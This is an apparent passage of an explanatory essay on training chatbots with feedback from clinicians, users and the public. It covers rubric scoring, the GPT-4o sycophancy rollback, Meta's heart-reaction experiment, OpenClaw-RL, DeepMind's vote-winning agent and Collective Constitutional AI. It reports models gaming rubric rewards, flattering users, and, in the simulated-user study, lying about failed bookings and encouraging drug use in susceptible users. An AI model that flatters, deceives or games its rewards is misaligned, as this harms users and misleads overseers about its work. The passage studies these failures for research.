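Even with a perfect grader, a model could exploit the scoring, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing the most important one. For example, a kind reply to the sleepless user that asks who is with them but never mentions medical help earns 8/15 = 0.53, more than the reply that urged medical help but played along with the mission.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this happens in practice. The researchers trained a small model on the summed points from medical rubrics, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On the detailed criteria for each conversation, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with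 about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

Making the answers 42% shorter did not change the second score, so length alone did not explain the result. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only when it also stopped the model from learning. Two model judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

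The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit only if a reply satisfies every criterion in the group. Suppose the three criteria about medical help, company and the mission form one group, worth 7 + 5 + 4 = 16, and kindness is scored separately, worth 3. The reply that never mentions medical help and the reply that plays along now each score 3/19 = 0.16. A curt reply that gets all three right scores 16/19 = 0.84. ProRubric also adds a sentence to each group naming something that forfeits all the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

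With ProRubric, the model scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' agreed ones. Both scores are higher than those from adding up points, but the 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers argue that the untrained model did well on the agreed criteria partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed criteria required. A hospital might still prefer the cautious answers.

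However, grouping removes some of the partial credit that Bansal and colleagues found useful. Two replies that fail a group in different ways get the same score, which gives GRPO less to learn from. As a compromise, ProRubric adds up the scores of two to five groups.

Other remedies do not change the points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the list varies between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric and repairs them before training. A clinician could also read the trained model's answers and rewrite the rubric, as Saunders and colleagues corrected their Blocker's labels after an Atari agent exposed a weakness in the Blocker.

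These results also mean that a rising HealthBench score is weaker evidence of better care. A model's total score can rise while the model gets worse at the decisions that matter most, so developers should report the critical criteria separately.

### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two raters who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree on 68% of them.

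How much the disagreement matters depends on its cause. Suppose every response is either acceptable or not, and each clinician judges correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of responses, close to the rate OpenAI found. In this case, asking more clinicians would reduce errors, because a majority of three would be right 94% of the time.

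But suppose clinicians agree on half of the responses and split evenly into two schools of thought over the other half. A random pair would then agree 75% of the time. Asking more clinicians would not resolve the disagreement, because the result would depend on which school had more members on the panel. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both situations.

One response to disagreement among experts is to train only on the points they agree about. *RubricsTree* (2026) did this with the HealthBench criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as making emergency referrals and responding appropriately under uncertainty. This gives the model a more reliable signal but no guidance on contested cases, where its behavior depends on the rest of its training. Another response is to have experts discuss their disagreements. For *HealthBench Professional*, a test based on clinicians' own use of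 ChatGPT, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This can correct oversights, but it may also replace a real disagreement with the view of the most persistent physician.

Some of these disagreements are about values rather than clinical questions. Two psychiatrists may agree about the risk to a user and still differ on whether a chatbot should keep urging professional help after the user has refused it. On Coyne's distinction, their expertise gives them authority on the risk but not on how much the user's autonomy is worth. For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about non-acute conversations. The study concluded that their views could complement clinical guidance but not replace it. That is reasonable for recognising an emergency, but less convincing for deciding how insistent a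 chatbot should be, because that decision mainly affects the users.

### Clinical approval and patient benefit

A reply that clinicians approve of may not help the person who receives it. OpenAI's measures, HealthBench and Transluce's test assess what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the user afterwards. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, published in August 2026. The review listed 22 types of harm, but concluded that it was still unclear how often invented facts, bias and flattery occurred or how they affected users.

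Clinicians' approval is still good evidence in some cases. Nobody needs a trial to know that a chatbot should not help someone plan a suicide, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people in crisis to a chatbot that did. A clinician can see most of what is wrong with a reply that does this just by reading it.

Clinicians' approval is weaker evidence about emotional reliance, which develops over weeks and depends on what the user does between conversations. When a lonely user tells ChatGPT that they prefer it to people, clinicians may approve of a reply that gently recommends human company. The user may then call a friend, or may feel rebuffed and move to a chatbot that never brings it up. Either way, the reply counts as a success in OpenAI's automated score of 97%. Researchers would have to follow users over time and ask about their friendships, their mood and whether they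 sought help to find out which happens more often.

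## A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions

Clinicians can read only a sample of a chatbot's conversations, but its users can rate every reply with a tap. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings as a reward in training GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a chatbot agrees with or praises a user it should correct.

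### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

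Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of their unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

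The user trial was poor evidence on this point because it relied partly on the same kind of signal that had helped train the model. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a trial, even if its advice is no better.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

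OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

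### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a chatbot what it thinks. It can call the plan brave, or it can point out that she might lose everything. Her approval can lead to flattery as follows:

1. She rates the reply straight away, when she knows how it made her feel but not whether the restaurant will survive.
2. If people in her position give more thumbs-ups to flattering replies, those replies get a higher reward.
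3. Training makes them more likely, both in this conversation and in others like it.
4. If the restaurant fails a year later, no rating records the failure, so nothing corrects the reward.

Other reward signals can outweigh user ratings, up to a point. Suppose the model flatters her 20% of the time before training, and the primary reward scores the candid reply 1 point higher than the flattering one. Of the ratings users give, 80% are thumbs-ups for flattering replies and 50% for candid ones. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the ratings favour flattery by an average of 0.6 points. The table shows the result of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, and the result if a second change to the training favours flattery by another 0.6 points.

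| Reward | Flattery's lead, in points | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1.0 | 3% |
| Primary reward and ratings | −0.4 | 10% |
| Primary reward, ratings and the second change | +0.2 | 27% |

With either change alone, the model flatters users less than it did before training, but with both it flatters them more. OpenAI's changes may have combined in a similar way. A test for sycophancy would have caught the problem early, since the first change alone raises the rate from 3% to 10%.

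*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, under light training pressure, a model agrees with a user's false belief more often if the reward model scores agreeing replies higher, on average, than correcting ones. To measure how often that happens, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

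They also derived the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, a penalty on replies that endorse a false belief. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.2 points would bring flattery back to 20%. But developers need a program that can recognise such replies, and a model can learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

### How far people prefer flattery

People prefer agreeable replies less than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preference data. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points of comparisons, and agreement was often most popular when the user was right.

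When users made moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, agreement led by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the question. The gap between the datasets fits this conjecture, though they also differ in their questions and instructions. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially risky to train on, because they normally come from the person who wrote the prompt.

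User ratings are only one source of sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how readily 30 open models from 10 families gave way to users at a total of 741 points in their training. Most models already gave way before post-training, which strengthened the tendency in some and weakened it in others. However, post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on.

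Removing human raters would not solve the problem either, although Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for feedback from written rules or other models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a model as the grader, rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

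### A live test with heart reactions

OpenAI has not published figures on the effect of its users' ratings, but Meta has reported a similar experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses from Meta's chatbot to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried, and gave each at least a million prompts from users.

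| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is another example of over-optimisation, with users' hearts as the training signal instead of annotators' choices.

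In their introduction, Han and colleagues say that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but the change in style also affected people who never react. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

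These users sent hearts to express affection or to say goodbye, not to choose misleading replies, but the training treated each heart as a rating of the reply.

### Singling out susceptible users

A chatbot with information about its users can also learn which ones to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users because the experiment could harm real people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons.

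| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Not hearing about a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A harmful choice that felt good at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

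The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first therapy experiment, every user rewarded it, which is unrealistic because many people in therapy value hard truths. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with fewer susceptible users. The model could see a short profile of each user, and the susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect persisted when the profiles did not mention gullibility.

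To see why so few users are enough, suppose susceptible users give encouragement +1 and sound advice 0, while everyone else gives encouragement −1 and sound advice +1.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Advise everyone soundly | 0.98 |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 1.00 |

Singling out susceptible users raises the average by only 0.02, which a company could easily miss. But in conversations with those users, encouragement scores a full point higher, and training can respond to that difference if the model can identify the users from the profiles.

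Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking model from lying about failed bookings. But it then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

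The experiment shows what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They saw similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Later work shows that newer models also adjust to the user, even without training on that user's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of an invented user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also increased it, so part of the effect came from the mere presence of personal details, whether or not they matched the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human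 Preferences* (2026), which favours adapting models to individuals, warns that such a model would hold information on which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each person.

### Learning from what users write back

A thumbs-down on the reply about the restaurant could mean that it was wrong, too long or too blunt. Users often explain which in their next message, and *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages to train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a person's computer. The model keeps learning while people use it, so they are in the loop in the narrower sense, whereas Meta's users gave their heart reactions before training began.

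A judge model reads each reply together with what happened next, and produces up to two signals. The first is a score of +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral. The judge rates a reply as good if the user says thanks or moves on, and as bad if the user asks for a change or repeats the request. The algorithm uses this score as an ordinary reward for the whole reply.

The second signal is a hint, which the judge writes only if the user's message contains a useful correction. Suppose a student asks the assistant to stop using bold headings:

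1. The judge turns this into a short instruction, such as "write in plain sentences".
2. The system adds the instruction to the original request and asks the same model how likely it would now be to write each *token*, meaning a word or part of a word, of its earlier reply.
3. Training makes tokens that the hint favours more likely, and the others less likely.

If the model had a 75% chance of opening with a heading and a 25% chance of opening with a plain sentence, the hint might change these to 40% and 60%. Training pushes each option up or down by its current probability times the change in the logarithm of that probability. This gives 0.75 × ln(0.40/0.75) = −0.47 for the heading and 0.25 × ln(0.60/0.25) = +0.22 for the sentence. The system limits the change in the logarithm to between −1 and 1 so that one odd hint cannot destabilize training. It also generates several hints and favors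 the one most consistent with what the model was already likely to write.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users. A student wanted homework help that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions the assistant needed before its first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row.

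| Method | Three users sharing one model | Separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in memory, no training (two systems) | 14.5 and 14.9 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

Adding hints to scores helps a lot, but hints alone work slowly because many messages contain no correction. The combination beat the memory systems only when the three users shared a model. When each user's model was trained separately, keeping notes about the user's wishes worked just as well, and a user can read and delete notes more easily than change a model's weights. These results are averages of five runs with a small model. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes similar gains for an earlier version, using a different measure.

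### What a correction in words leaves unsolved

Written feedback can separate tone from substance. If the woman with the restaurant plan replies, "You may be right, but be kinder about it", a hint can teach the model to be gentler while keeping the warning. A thumbs-down would count against both the tone and the warning. Learning from replies also uses feedback from people who never press a rating button.

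It does not help if she rejects the warning itself. If she writes, "No, you're wrong, it's a great investment", the judge's instructions are to treat a request for correction as a sign that the reply failed. The model might then get a hint to be more positive about the investment, which would teach it how to give in. Hidden failures also remain a problem. When a booking fails, the error message counts against the attempt, but if the assistant then says the booking succeeded and the user replies "thanks", the lie scores +1.

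The teacher's results illustrate the risk. Before training, the assistant commented on one pupil's work with "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards, it wrote a long paragraph of praise with emojis and told the pupil that many others miss a key step, although it had no evidence about other pupils. The training produced the warmth the teacher had asked for, but the test checked for phrases such as "well done!", not whether the praise was deserved.

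When users share a model, one user's feedback can also affect everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

### What users are in a position to judge

User feedback still has value. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. A user knows whether a recipe suited her kitchen or an explanation made sense to her, while an annotator can only guess. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

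User reactions are also plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each sent one message a week and reacted as rarely as Meta's users, OpenAI would collect half a million reactions a week. These reactions also reflect real use, including requests that no test designer thought of. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Users also helped expose the GPT-4o problem, since OpenAI relied partly on their feedback in deciding to withdraw the update.

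Ratings are most trustworthy when the user can see the result at once and is the person most affected by it, as with the length or format of an answer. They are least trustworthy when the user asks because she does not know the answer, or when any harm comes later. *Position* (2026) argues that optimising for immediate approval can conflict with people's long-term interests, and describes conversations in which a chatbot's supportive language strengthened users' delusions.

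OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses when to measure, but the company also has to measure something other than continued use. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so a company that measured retention could reward much the same cheerfulness. It would learn more by asking the woman with the restaurant plan a year later whether the advice had served her well, though the model that gave it would probably no longer be in use.

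## Representatives of the public

A chatbot's users can react to its replies, but many of the people an AI system affects never use it, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) asked how a whole society could supervise such systems when its members want different things.

Rahwan starts with the example of a pilot who oversees an autopilot. Everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, so the pilot only has to notice mistakes, correct them and take responsibility for the result. Software that drives millions of cars, however, affects people with conflicting interests. Settings that protect passengers may put pedestrians at more risk. A speed limit of zero would prevent every accident but make driving pointless, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Rahwan summarizes society-in-the-loop as "SITL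 = HITL + Social Contract", which means human-in-the-loop supervision plus an agreement among the people affected about which values the system should serve, who benefits and who bears the burdens.

Rahwan left open how people would reach such an agreement. Researchers at DeepMind later trained an agent to win people's votes. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a chatbot on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on.

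### A game about sharing money

In DeepMind's project, described in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), four people play an investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, or 10 in the equal version. Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a sharing rule divides it among the players.

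The researchers took three rules from political philosophy. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 times their contribution. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the richest player gives 5 of their 10 coins, and the other three, who have 4 coins each, give 4, 1 and 0. The fund holds 10 coins and grows to 16.

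| Player | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 5 of 10 | 4 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Gives 4 of 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Gives 1 of 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gives 0 of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the poorer player who gave everything finishes the round with 4 coins, while the one who gave nothing finishes with 8. Each coin in the fund returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, and real players gave less as the game went on. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 for every coin, which encourages everyone to give, but the richest player finishes with 13 coins and nobody else has more than 6.4.

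The liberal egalitarian rule gives the richest player too little incentive to contribute. If all four players give everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins and each receives 8.8. The richest player would do better by keeping their 10 coins, which would leave the others with only 6.4 each. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

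### Training an agent to win votes

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people. Each network sees what all four players received, gave and got back, and predicts how many coins its player will give next.
3. They trained an agent to divide the fund among these simulated players. Its reward was the number of votes it could expect against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-written rules in a simulated tournament.
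4. New people played under the agent's rule and a rival, then voted. The researchers used the new records to improve the simulated players and repeated the cycle.

A simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the player's total payout over the ten rounds, divided by the number of coins he or she receives each round. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it best predicted votes in their pilot studies. It makes poorer players' votes cheaper to win. If rule A pays 4 coins more over the whole game, a player with 4 coins a round votes for it with a probability of 80%, and a player with 10 coins a round with a probability of 64%.

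The agent's rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. The researchers could describe the rule in such simple terms because they gave the agent no memory, so it can consider only the current round.

### How people voted

Each group of four new players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted between them. The more votes a rule received, the more likely it was to be used in a final game for extra money, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

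| Rival | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

(The preprint by Koster and colleagues gives 63.3% for the last comparison.)

For the fourth comparison, the researchers replaced the imitated humans with simulated players that adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, the resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players. Real players in the richest position soon stopped contributing, and groups earned less overall. When everyone started with 10 coins, people liked the two rules about equally. Training on records of human play helped mainly when players started with unequal amounts.

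The human referees were 61 former players who earned £2 for every vote they won. They were less willing than the agent to give the richest player a small payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously. They had played three full practice games with simulated players, whereas the agent had trained on about 10 million. The agent therefore beat briefly trained amateurs, which is less demanding than beating people who design such rules for a living.

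The agent's rule faced its closest contest against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no reliable lead when inequality was greatest, winning 47.4% of the votes across the two most unequal versions of the game. The preprint also reports the simulated players' votes.

| Coins per round for each poorer player | Simulated votes for the agent's rule | Real votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
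| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 (equal) | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulated voters gave the agent a narrow win in every version. Real voters gave it a large win when all players had the same number of coins, but rejected it by 210 votes to 162 when the poorer players had only 2 coins. That defeat could be partly chance, because four people who play together have similar experiences, so their votes are not independent. No person voted while the agent trained, so it received no feedback that it was doing badly in that version.

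The agent therefore learned from voters through a model of people, as a chatbot learns from raters through a reward model. Koster and colleagues used a model of people because training directly with them would have been too slow and expensive. Real players were in the loop in a narrower sense, since the votes and moves of one group helped train the simulated players for the next.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a circular problem with this approach. Designing a good rule requires an accurate model of how people behave under it, but nobody can observe that behaviour until the rule exists. Repeating the cycle partly solves this, because each new rule produces data that the previous model lacked.

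### When the minority is poor

The agent could in principle have won three votes out of four by taking from the richest player. This strategy failed for the rule trained on rational players because the richest player could stop contributing. If the others have 2 coins each, the richest player supplies up to 10 of the 16 coins in the fund, so the majority depends on those contributions.

A poor minority would have no such power. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. The fourth player can supply at most 2 of the 32 coins, so the others could take the returns on those 2 coins and lose very little when that player stopped contributing. The agent would have some reason to avoid this, because it maximised votes and did not just need a majority, but it could still win up to 75% of the votes without the fourth player.

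Koster and colleagues deliberately made the better-off player the minority, as in most societies, and they acknowledge that trading off majority and minority preferences needs more work. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the agent's objective, much as laws do. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and a simple majority vote is a poor way to settle that.

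The votes also reflect people's interests more than their idea of justice. After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, and their belief about which rule would benefit them personally was by far the strongest predictor of their vote. The players were crowdworkers in the UK and the US who received rich or poor positions at random, so a player with 2 coins did not represent poor people outside the game.

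### Maximising wealth without a vote

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the agent hands out units from the pool, and the players earn the units they decide not to return. The returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200. The game ends early if the pool is empty.

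Simple rules for dividing the shares failed. When everyone received an equal share, people kept too much, and only 5% of games lasted the full 40 rounds. When players received shares in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but none of them ended with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so could never rejoin.

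The agent also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under its rule, 65% of games lasted, and in more than half of those, all four players were still taking part. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates this pattern. It divides a fraction w = (R/200)²² of the pool equally, where R is the pool's current size, and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. When the pool is full, at 200 units, the rule divides all of it equally. The equally divided fraction falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180.

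Players earned more with a retrained version of the agent than with the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. Yet they clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. This may be partly because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but had told players only the agent's goal. Still, an agent that raises people's earnings does not necessarily win their approval, so developers have to ask people to find out what they prefer.

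### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Chatbot developers need to know what people think of many kinds of behaviour, so Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public for general principles. They built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to choose the better reply in each pair. These choices serve as preference data.

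The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions.

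To choose among these, the researchers divided participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement is included.

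Huang and colleagues produced a constitution of 75 principles by merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in it also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

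They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seed.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 | 22 |

The 22-point gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and means that raters would favour the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

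### What the principles did in practice

The public model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as the principles on impartiality would encourage. Participants may well have wanted this. A model that stays neutral because the public asked it to can still score badly on a test of whose opinions it expresses.

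Other results seem further from what participants intended. One principle favours the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was always learning and that more data made it smarter, which wrongly suggests that it learns as people use it. Participants had voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples next time.

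These are selected examples. Rahwan's scheme also requires a way to check that a system keeps to the agreement, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later work on writing and testing constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles.

### Who counts as the public

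The sample was less representative than its size and quotas suggest. Huang and colleagues invited only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They used this filter because pilot studies without it had produced more spam. They argued it would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT would not have recently discussed and read about generative AI, so the sample probably overrepresented people with a particular interest in AI. The survey company also could not balance the sample by race.

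Quotas may miss the traits that matter most to people. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, studied when people feel that a panel represents them. Age, gender and similar traits mattered when the topic was climate policy, but political alignment and concern about the climate mattered more. Panels that met demographic quotas matched the wider pool's climate concern no better than random samples did, even when the quotas also covered politics. By analogy, a panel on AI could match the population's demographics and still include too many AI enthusiasts.

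Careful selection may still be better than none. *Sortition* means choosing a panel by lottery, often within quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies it to the raters who supply preference data. GPT-5.2 ranked several versions of a small model by how well their answers followed the 75 public principles. The version based on a panel with strict quotas came first, ahead of the one based on the full pool of raters. However, the judge was a language model, the principles came from the constitution written by Huang and colleagues' filtered sample, and other Americans were not asked whether the winning model spoke for them.

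### What consensus leaves out

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, in which the majority's principles also govern people who disagreed. This is true, but the majorities had to be large. A statement that the two groups supported equally needed 85% support in each.

That protects a large group with distinctive views, but not a small one. Suppose a principle would harm 5% of participants, who all vote against it, while everyone else votes for it. Even if all the objectors belong to the smaller group, 86% of that group still agrees, and the principle passes with a score of 0.86. The method identifies groups from voting patterns, so it protects those that differ across many statements. It may miss people who share a disability or a religion but otherwise vote like everyone else.

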